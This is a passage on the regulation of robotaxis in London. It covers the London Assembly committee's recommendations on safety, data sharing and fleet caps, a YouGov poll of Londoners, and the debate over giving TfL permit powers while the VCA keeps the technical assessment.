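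The committee recommended strict safety standards, closer arrangements with the police and emergency services, extensive data sharing and compulsory monitoring of empty miles. It also wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes when the full law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A YouGov survey for the committee found that 42% of Londoners opposed the cars and 29% supported them, according to the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026).

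Making TfL responsible for the permits would put one local body in charge of fleet size, congestion and enforcement in London. That would not be a good reason for TfL to repeat the VCA's technical assessment, which requires people who can examine neural networks and simulators. In June Connick said that the government had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review. Mayor Sadiq Khan has since asked for more powers and raised the possibility of capping the number of cars. On 3 December the Assembly called on him and TfL to research how the technology could serve public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).
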